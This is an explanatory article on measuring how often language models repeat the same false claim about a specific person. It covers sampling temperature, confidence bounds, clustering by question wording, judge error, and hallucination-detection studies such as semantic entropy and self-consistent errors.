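# Measuring how consistently language models repeat false claims about specific real people

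## What is being measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make false claims about real people. Evaluators who study these errors want to know how often a model repeats a particular one. A model may make the same false claim in one answer out of a hundred, or in nearly every answer however the question is worded. The repeat rate is the share of answers that assert the same false claim, even if they word it differently.

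In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave a different false answer each time it was asked the same question. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's summary of the same research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

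Suppose an invented person, Odile Tarrant, is a structural engineer born in Leeds, and a model asked a hundred times where Tarrant was born answers "Lyon" every time. Any single answer about Tarrant is fluent, specific and false, much like any single answer about Kalai. But someone who asks for Kalai's birthday twice will probably notice that something is wrong, while everyone who asks about Tarrant will get the same answer, and asking again will seem to confirm it.

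### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, w₁ … wₙ, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" after "New Orleans is in" and very little on "banana". The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

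The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. At temperature T, the system raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and the first token's probability falls to about 47 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the system takes the most likely token at every step, which produces the greedy answer.

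The greedy answer is a poor guide to how strongly a model favours a value. If a model gives one birthday a probability of 5 percent and every other date less, it will return that birthday every time at temperature zero, just as it would if the probability were 99 percent. An evaluator who asked only at temperature zero would score the two cases as equally repeatable.

Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, reports that engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, the most common of them 78 times. The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum, and on most servers that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling at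 the time. When the engineers used routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts matched.

Repeat rates have to count answers with the same meaning, even when the wording differs. The Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City, but an evaluator who compared only the wording would wrongly record a disagreement.

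When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is a further source of variation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities. Sampling a hundred answers from one piece of reasoning would therefore tend to overstate a model's consistency, so a fair measurement generates new reasoning for each answer.

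### Person, property, value

Counting repeats requires a rule for when two answers make the same claim. The usual notation for a claim is a triple of person, property and value. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a browser tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. The false claim that Odile Tarrant was born in Lyon is written as (Odile Tarrant, place of birth, Lyon), and both "She was born in Lyon" and "a native of Lyon" assert it. The triple's repeat rate is the number of answers that assert it divided by the total number of answers, including those in which the model declines to name a place.

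The notation also shows what a test can vary. An evaluator can reword the question while keeping all three parts the same, or keep the property and change the person's name.

Some claims don't fit the triple well. Staufer and colleagues point out that people have several employers and move house, so a property may have more than one true value, and a value that is false today may have been true ten years ago. Judgements are even harder to fit. A date of birth is either right or wrong, but no record can settle whether somebody's father was a good cook.

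### Four sources of a false claim

The claim that Tarrant was born in Lyon could come from any of four sources. Each should produce a different pattern of answers when an evaluator repeats the question, rewords it, changes the name or switches off web search. The table lists these patterns.

| Source | Same question again | Question reworded | Another name | Web search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
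| One-off sampling error | Other places mostly replace Lyon | Answers scatter again | Answers scatter again | Answers still scatter |
| Stable false claim | Lyon recurs | Lyon recurs | Lyon disappears | Lyon remains |
| Default guess | Lyon recurs | Lyon usually recurs | Lyon remains for similar names, or for almost anyone | Lyon remains |
| Retrieval error | Lyon recurs while the same page ranks high | Depends on which pages the new wording brings up | Depends on the new search results | Lyon disappears |

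Kalai's birthday is an example of a one-off sampling error. The model has nothing specific to go on and spreads its probability over many dates. Kalai and colleagues connect this with facts that appear only once in the training text. A repeated answer means more when many answers were plausible. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so two identical wrong answers already suggest more than chance. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but every response was 2 or 3. When there are so few plausible numbers, wrong answers will often match by chance.

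A stable false claim recurs across samples and rewordings, and is specific to the person. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed the basic test in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, before most of the experiments existed. When a user regenerates an answer, its meaning will vary widely if the model is making something up, but will vary little if the model's weights (the numbers set by training) hold incorrect information. Their example of incorrect information in the weights was a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup and which still named France as champions.

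Low variation is not enough, because default guesses also recur. Staufer and colleagues tested eight models on 50 properties, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 non-existent people. They measured how strongly each model's answers converged on one value, and this score generally separated the two groups. Yet models also converged strongly on "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for the start of a phone number, most clearly for the non-existent people. No training text describes those people, so these answers must be defaults. Only one model, Ministral 8B, spread its answers almost evenly over the possible values for non-existent people.

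A model's default answer can also depend on the person's name. Odile is a French first name, and a model might well answer "Lyon" for many people named Odile. Staufer and colleagues found signs of this in a study with ordinary users. Among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, the model's guesses were right 50.3 percent of the time, against 28.4 percent for the others. When a name suggests the wrong background, the same default produces a false claim, possibly in every answer.

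With retrieval, where the system searches the web and answers from what it finds, the error lies partly outside the model. The same question can get a different answer the next day because page rankings have changed, so a count of repeated claims holds only for the day it was made. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, a 2026 opinion paper by Magnussen and Böhme, adds a distinction that matters for repair: the model may accurately repeat a page that is wrong, or it may misstate a page that is right. Switching off the search removes both errors, so telling them apart requires reading the page.

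A single answer is not enough to identify the source of a claim. Staufer and colleagues stress that a model can produce the same word from a record in its training text, an inference from the name or a guess from population averages. The sources also combine. For example, a search for Tarrant may bring up an accurate page about a different Odile Tarrant.

### Kinds of inaccuracy

That last case is an error about identity, one of eight dimensions in which Magnussen and Böhme sort inaccurate personal data. They worked from incident databases, data protection complaints and the research literature, started with five dimensions and extended them to eight after discussions with experts. The dimensions describe what is wrong with a claim and leave open how often it recurs:

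- Fact: the model makes something up about the person, sometimes with invented references.
- Role: the event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong.
- Relation: a real connection turns into a different one, so that the winner of an organisation's award becomes its employee.
- Identity: the model confuses or merges people who have the same or similar names.
- Time: the information is out of date or attached to the wrong date.
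- Location: the place is wrong, for instance Cambridge in England instead of Cambridge, Massachusetts.
- Context: the information lands in the wrong setting, as when a line from a Bob Marley song becomes a statement in an interview.
- Inference: the model draws a conclusion that nothing supports, such as that a woman must be a mother.

One false claim can fall under several of these categories, and Magnussen and Böhme expect to revise the scheme. The role and identity categories matter most for studying repetition. In both, the model bases the false claim on something real.

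In a typical role error, a model names the person who reported a crime as the person who committed it. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely presented the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the offender in cases he had covered. The same can happen to a whistleblower. The reporter's name and the crime do appear together in the source text, perhaps in dozens of articles. One would expect this kind of error to recur far more often than an invented birthday, because every article strengthens the association and few state that the reporter is innocent.

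In an identity error, a model says something about a person that is true of someone else. Magnussen and Böhme cite a model that merged two American senators named Grundy, who served a century apart, into one man with both terms of office. To test current models, Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures. They asked three models to label the person's occupation from the text alone, with "cannot determine" as an option. When the text mentioned no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when the same text used a made-up name. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country. When the text stated a different occupation, none of the three models ever chose the public figure's.

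A model confuses a person with a famous namesake only when information about that person is missing, as most of it is for a private person about whom little has been published. The error is also easy to miss, because 98.6 percent of the unsupported labels were correct about the famous namesake, and a fact-checker who looked up the name would have accepted them.

Magnussen and Böhme argue that technical research has largely neglected all of this. They reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models and found that the surveys cover leaks and attacks, but none mentions the accuracy of personal data. Lawyers have written more on the subject. The review is short and appears in an opinion paper. It is better evidence about privacy research than about the large literature on hallucination, which covers many of the same errors but doesn't treat errors about people separately.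 Their complaint about the lack of data is harder to dispute, because they found very few documented cases, many of which came to light after somebody complained.

They also set a standard that differs from the repeat rate. Their ideal model passes on information unchanged, so a model that faithfully repeats a false newspaper story has not introduced any inaccuracy. The repeat rate counts that story like any other false claim, because it makes little difference to the person concerned who made the error first.

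### What "belief" means here

Researchers often describe a stable false claim as something the model "believes". The word is shorthand for behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)" sense of the term and treated consistency under rewording as one mark of belief. The models they tested, tiny by present standards, scored under 70 percent. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) goes further, defining a stated belief as just a response sampled when the model is asked what it believes.

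A model's answers to prompts may not reveal any settled state. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never picked one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals. Herrmann and Levinstein think that behaviour is weak evidence in any case and would look inside the model for a representation of truth. They would count that representation as belief-like only if it were accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output.

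Smolin and Wilder tested how much the word explains. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, inferred a single number per case from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The cases concerned kidney disease, a party game and social science experiments, so the result may not hold for facts about named people. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open.

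The measurement does not depend on whether a model believes what it says. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot literally believes anything, but they test for incorrect information in the weights by regenerating the answer and seeing whether it changes. People who disagree about whether models have beliefs would still get the same number from the same hundred answers about Tarrant.

The objection does limit how far that number generalizes. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, observe that a model can give two claims equal support when each is presented alone, but abandon one more easily when it appears with other statements the model also treats as plausible. They scored this fragility from the internal states of 12 models in three subject areas. In 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject, the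 more fragile claims among those with equal support shifted more on average when a user kept challenging them. A model might answer "Lyon" in a hundred fresh conversations and still abandon that answer in one where the user has already mentioned Leeds.

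## How many repeated answers are needed

If a model answers "Lyon" 100 times out of 100 to a question about Odile Tarrant, it clearly favours that answer. Evaluators often collect far fewer answers. For example, one definition of a self-consistent error requires only the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. How much 15 answers establish can be calculated with elementary probability, but the calculation depends on a few assumptions that are easy to break. Numbers below without a named source are original calculations from standard formulas.

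### Bounds on the repeat rate

Suppose an evaluator asks 15 times where Tarrant was born, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings. If the true repeat rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of getting "Lyon" every time is p¹⁵. That chance is 46 percent when p is 0.95, 21 percent when p is 0.90 and under 4 percent when p is 0.80. It falls to 5 percent when p is 0.05^(1/15), or about 0.82. If all 15 answers are "Lyon", this value is the lower bound on the repeat rate with one-sided 95 percent confidence.

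The chance that "Lyon" never appears in 15 answers is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is about 5 percent when p = 0.18. Fifteen answers without the false claim are therefore compatible with a model that makes it to more than one user in six.

| Answers collected | Claim in all of them: rate is above | Claim in none of them: rate is below | Chance of missing a claim made in 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 77% |
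| 15 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 21% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.6% |

If a model makes a false claim in 5 percent of its answers, 15 samples will miss it almost half the time, and 59 are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a claim made in 1 percent of answers, 299 are needed, a figure that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gives for tests of harmful output. Kaur adds that the rarer the behaviour is, the less information a clean result carries. Even 520 harmless answers hardly help to decide whether the true rate is 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent.

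For counts in between, the lower bound is the rate that would produce a count that high or higher 5 percent of the time, and the upper bound is the rate that would produce a count that low or lower 5 percent of the time. Twelve repeats in 15 give a range from 0.56 to 0.94. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a manufacturing example in which four defective items out of 20 put the true share between 7 and 40 percent. Both ranges use Clopper–Pearson bounds, which statisticians call exact because they are calculated from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

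The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when every answer is the same, a case that measurements of consistency need to handle. If all 15 answers are "Lyon", p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin of error is also zero, even though 15 answers can't establish the rate exactly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the formula for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, responded with simulations of small tests. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time contained it 92.5 percent of the time.

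Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because exact bounds tend to be wider than necessary. The choice makes little difference for 15 repeats out of 15. The Wilson lower bound is 0.85, and the Bayesian one is 0.83 if all rates are assumed equally likely beforehand.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is a reasonable number for a claim that appears in a large share of answers but a small one for a rare claim, since a claim that appears in 5 percent of answers has about an 8 percent chance of not appearing in any of 50 samples.

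### Temperature changes the count

Each of these bounds applies to one temperature setting. Suppose the model's answer about Tarrant's birthplace depends on a single word choice, and at temperature 1 the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.70 and "Paris" 0.30. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Lyon" rises to 0.70²/(0.70² + 0.30²), or about 0.84. The probability that 15 independent answers are all "Lyon" then rises from about 0.005 to about 0.08.

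| Temperature | Probability of "Lyon" | Chance of 15 "Lyon" answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same model, but two laboratories testing it, one at temperature 1 and one at 0.25, could disagree about whether it has a self-consistent error. A repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature, and an evaluator who wants to know what users see should test at the setting the product uses. When the claim is part of a longer answer, lowering the temperature also affects every word before it, so no simple formula predicts how the repeat rate will change.

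Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, as some evaluators do, because it can also change the average score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from one third to one over a set of true-or-false questions. Its average score is two thirds at temperature 1 and three quarters at temperature 0. When a model answers in one word, without reasoning first, and the developer makes the probabilities available, Miller recommends reading them directly. For Tarrant, that would give 0.70 without any sampling.

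### One wording is one piece of evidence

A hundred answers to "Where was Odile Tarrant born?" measure the repeat rate for that wording very well. They are weak evidence about "What is Odile Tarrant's birthplace?", because anything in the first wording that makes the model more likely to say Lyon affects all hundred answers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation statistics, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different margins of error. Users phrase the question in their own ways, so an estimate of what the public will hear about Tarrant has to cover the wider population.

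Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies their correction, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, to language model data. The correction divides the number of answers by a "design effect" to get the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. With B answers per wording, the design effect is 1 + ρ(B − 1), where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between wordings.

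Take ten wordings with ten answers each and a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 100 answers are worth about 18. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same ten wordings would raise that only to about 20, which is also the ceiling. Writing more wordings helps far more:

| How the evaluator divides 100 answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
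|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 answers | 50.5 | 2 |
| 5 wordings, 20 answers each | 10.5 | 10 |
| 10 wordings, 10 answers each | 5.5 | 18 |
| 50 wordings, 2 answers each | 1.5 | 67 |
| 100 wordings, 1 answer each | 1 | 100 |

The value 0.5 is an assumption. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, scored by whether each answer named an individual. The prompts asked for an estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker. With 20 answers per prompt, the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. The prompts also differed in city, trade and language, so the figure is a poor guide to rewordings of a single question. Still, it shows that even a fairly low correlation can make the effective sample a small fraction of the answers collected.

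The wordings should also resemble what people type. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Answers were more stable for questions the researchers wrote than for questions from existing collections, one of which consists of real chatbot conversations. An evaluator who writes ten tidy paraphrases may therefore overestimate how often a claim recurs.

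### Splitting the variation

An overall repeat rate of 50 percent can describe two very different models. One answers "Lyon" half the time under every wording. The other always answers "Lyon" under five wordings and never under the other five. To tell them apart, the evaluator splits the variation into two parts:

total variation = variation between wordings + average variation within a wording

If wording j has repeat rate pⱼ and the average over wordings is p̄, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). It is the sum of a between-wording part, which is the variance of the pⱼ, and a within-wording part, which is the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The total is 0.25 for both models, but it lies entirely within wordings for the first and entirely between them for the second. A correlation of about 0.5 falls between these two cases. For example, if five wordings have a repeat rate of 85 percent and five have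 a rate of 15 percent, the between part is 0.1225 and the within part is 0.1275.

The observed rates for the ten wordings will vary somewhat more than the true ones, because each comes from only ten answers. The extra variance is the variance within wordings divided by the number of answers per wording, here about 0.013, and the evaluator should subtract it before concluding that wording matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits variance the same way for whole benchmarks, into prediction noise (from asking one question again) and data noise (from the choice of questions). Miller calculates that when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between zero and one, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds.

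The usual adjustment for clustering is unreliable with only ten wordings. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group. A cruder method is to treat each wording as one observation. If "Lyon" is the majority answer under all ten, and the ten are a fair sample, the exact lower bound on the share of similar wordings with that majority answer is 74 percent.

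A model's errors can be correlated without being the same. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of each mortgage question, with different documents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from "consistent false belief" rather than chance.

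A model can get a question wrong repeatedly without repeating the same false claim, because some questions are harder than others. For example, a model might guess at random when it errs, with an error rate of 1 percent on four fifths of the questions and 60 percent on the rest. When asked a question again, it would be 8.8 times as likely to err if its first answer was wrong as if it was right, even if it never gave the same wrong answer twice. Distinguishing a stable false claim from repeated failure on a hard question therefore requires counting identical claims.

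### When the judge makes mistakes

Somebody has to decide whether each answer asserts the claim, and with thousands of answers that is usually another language model. Such a judge has a sensitivity, the share of real assertions it catches, and a specificity, the share of other answers it correctly passes over. The rate it reports is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

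If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 percent, it will on average detect a claim in 5 percent of answers when the model never makes it, and in 95 percent when the model always does. These errors most affect strict definitions of consistency, such as those requiring a claim to appear in every answer or in none. If the errors are independent, a claim present in all 15 answers has only a 46 percent chance of being detected in every one, and a claim absent from all 15 has a 54 percent chance of being detected at least once.

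Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn the formula round to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, an observed rate of 14 percent becomes (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90, or 10 percent. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's two error rates from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. In an example from Lee and colleagues with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 labelled answers, however many unlabelled answers there are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With 60 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one point in the observed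 rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

Asking the judge again does little to correct its errors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge each item ten times. On the part of the test where half the answers were correct and half incorrect, the ten verdicts agreed so closely that they carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. The judges were fairly small models checking answers to reasoning problems, and larger ones may err less often, but a judge that misreads "a native of Lyon" once will probably misread it again. When the test covers only one person, the evaluator can avoid this problem by reading the answers.

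### Screening thousands of names

Suppose a developer screens 10,000 people for stable false claims, and the model's most common false claim about each person has a true repeat rate of 0.70. With 15 samples per person, about 47 people would show the same false claim in all 15 by chance alone. Reporting that the model is always wrong about these people would be a mistake in all 47 cases.

For one person, five identical answers in a row are enough to reject a repeat rate of 0.5 or less, because 0.5⁵ is about 3 percent. Applied to 10,000 people whose true rates are all exactly 0.5, that rule would wrongly flag more than 300. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent by dividing that 5 percent by the number of names. For 10,000 names, this raises the requirement from five identical answers to 18, which is still manageable.

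The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the names flagged. The evaluator ranks the names by the probability of their results at a rate of 0.5, lowest first, and flags the top k if the kth probability is no more than 0.05 × k/10,000. If 100 people had 11 identical answers out of 11, the evaluator would flag all 100, since 0.5¹¹ is just under the threshold of 0.0005. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, includes corrections for multiple tests and standard errors clustered by question.

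Corrections of this kind don't help if the evaluator picks the claim after seeing the answers. The false birthplace that came up most often in the first 15 samples probably came up more often than its true rate would suggest. The safest remedy is to use the first batch only to choose the names and claims, then count repeats in a second batch. Of the 47 names above that showed 15 out of 15 by chance, fewer than one on average would do so again. A second batch also leaves the evaluator with a list short enough to check by hand, which matters because a judge with 95 percent specificity would wrongly flag about 7,500 of the first 150,000 answers even if none contained a false claim.

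### Stopping early

Most names in a large screen will yield no claim worth pursuing, so collecting 59 or 100 answers for each would waste most of the budget. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the evaluator stop as soon as the answers clearly favour one of two rates. For example, the evaluator could set 0.05 as the rate of a one-off sampling error and 0.5 as the rate of a claim worth pursuing, and accept a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

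The evaluator starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after every answer. A repeat is ten times as likely at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.05, so each repeat multiplies the ratio by 10. Any other answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The evaluator stops and accepts the higher rate when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or the lower rate when it falls to 1/19. Two repeats at the start end the test with a ratio of 100. Five other answers at the start also end it, by bringing the ratio down to 0.04. The sequence Nice, Lyon, Lyon gives 0.53 × 10 × 10 = 53 and ends the test after three answers.

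If the true rate is 0.05, this test needs about six answers on average and wrongly accepts the higher rate about 2 percent of the time. If the true rate is 0.5, it needs between four and five answers and misses the claim about 4 percent of the time. The smallest fixed-size test that keeps both errors under 5 percent needs 11 answers for every name. However, the shorter test only chooses between two rates, so it gives a poor estimate of the true rate. Two repeats in two answers rule out a rate of 0.05, but the exact lower bound is only 0.22. If the true rate is 0.2, the test accepts the higher rate more than a third of the time.

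The bounds from the start of this section do not hold if the evaluator stops when the estimate looks precise enough. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of questions chosen in advance. Someone who keeps asking until "Lyon" comes up three times in a row will eventually succeed, even if the model gives that answer only 5 percent of the time. A confidence sequence is an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever they stop, but it has to be wider. One simple version, which averages the evidence over all possible repeat rates, gives a lower bound of 0.68 for 15 repeats out of 15, compared with 0.82 for the fixed-size bound. For 100 out of 100, the bounds are 0.93 and 0.97.

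Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, apply the same idea to a different question, whether an answer chosen beforehand is the model's most frequent. Their method keeps sampling until that answer is clearly ahead of the runner-up and ahead of any answer that has not yet appeared. The number of samples it needs rises steeply as the gap between the top two answers shrinks. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for the item that each search engine most often listed first. Eight runs almost always identified that item when it led by at least 40 percentage points. When it led by ten points or less, eight runs identified it about half the time, and 25 runs only about 60 percent of the time.

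## Experiments that ask the same question many times

Researchers first asked models the same question repeatedly to catch errors. A model that lacks specific information tends to change its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday, so disagreement between its answers suggests that it may be inventing them. An evaluator can check for disagreement without a reference work or access to the model's weights. But the method misses false claims that a model makes every time.

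### Disagreement as a warning sign

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tested the idea mostly on text about people. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages, and human annotators labelled each sentence for accuracy. The researchers then drew 20 more passages on each subject at temperature 1.0 and checked how far they supported each original sentence. GPT-3 tended to repeat facts it had learned, while the details it invented tended to change or contradict each other. GPT-3 was very unreliable by present standards. The annotators found errors in 73 percent of the sentences, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have been right almost three-quarters of the time.

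Comparing samples is harder when a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how widely answers spread across different meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Another language model judged entailment, and it was also given the question because an answer such as "Lyon" isn't a statement on its own.

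As answers to the question of where Odile Tarrant was born, "Lyon" and "Her birthplace was Lyon" entail each other. "Lyon" also entails "France", but "France" does not entail "Lyon", so those two go into separate groups. If group i contains a share pᵢ of the answers, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose six of ten answers mean Lyon, three mean Paris and one means Leeds, the true birthplace. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten different places would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights the groups by the model's token probabilities, but simple counts worked about as well.

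A detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy calculated from the exact wording.

Mutual entailment can be too strict. Asked when a television service launched, a model gave only the year in some answers and the full date in others. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. The same thing would happen with dates of birth. To count repeats of one claim, an evaluator needs entailment in only one direction. The answer "born on 3 May 1961" entails the claim "born in 1961" and should count towards that claim's repeat rate.

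### Counting claims across biographies

If a model rewrites a sentence about someone's family in a biography, the new version may be about their profession, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the first was reliable. Farquhar and colleagues instead asked questions about each claim. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and extracted 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over the six questions, separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

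The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only 45 false claims. The 18 new answers per claim were also not independent, because each prompt included the biography up to that point, and a false statement near the start could influence all of them. An evaluator who wants to measure the repeat rate should ask the question in a fresh conversation.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with several others, some of which build networks of claims and responses. The simplest method, which measures how far the resampled answers entail each claim in the original answer, did at least as well as the complicated ones. *IUQ* (2026) starts from a similar score, the fraction of sampled responses that entail the claim. For a false claim, that is the repeat rate across biographies. *IUQ*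 then adjusts the score for unfaithful claims earlier in the text, since one error can lead to others.

This count is harder to interpret when some answers omit the claim. Suppose that 8 of 20 biographies say that Tarrant was born in Lyon and the other 12 leave out her birthplace. The repeat rate is 40 percent across all the biographies, but 100 percent among those that name a birthplace. Both rates are useful, because the first describes how often people who ask for a biography will read the claim, and the second suggests how often they will get it if they ask about her birthplace. One of the scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested is closer to the second rate, because it compares support with contradiction and leaves out the neutral category.

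Other recent studies of biographies evaluate uncertainty scores. *AGSC* (2026) generated five biographies for each of 500 subjects and tested whether greater uncertainty went with lower accuracy, but it checked the facts in only the first of the five. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026) used biographies of fictional people, in which a recurring detail would most likely be a default guess. We can't infer from how well a score detects errors how many false claims about a person are stable. The experiments that directly count repeated errors use trivia, science, mathematics and mortgage files.

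### Errors that come back in every sample

The clearest evidence comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed. Answers again counted as having the same meaning if each entailed the other. Another language model graded the answers for correctness, and its grades differed from a human check in only 1 of 300 cases.

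Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions from TriviaQA and SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may not continue in current ones. The low temperature also makes agreement more likely, and a model can give 15 matching answers even if its repeat rate is well below 100 percent.

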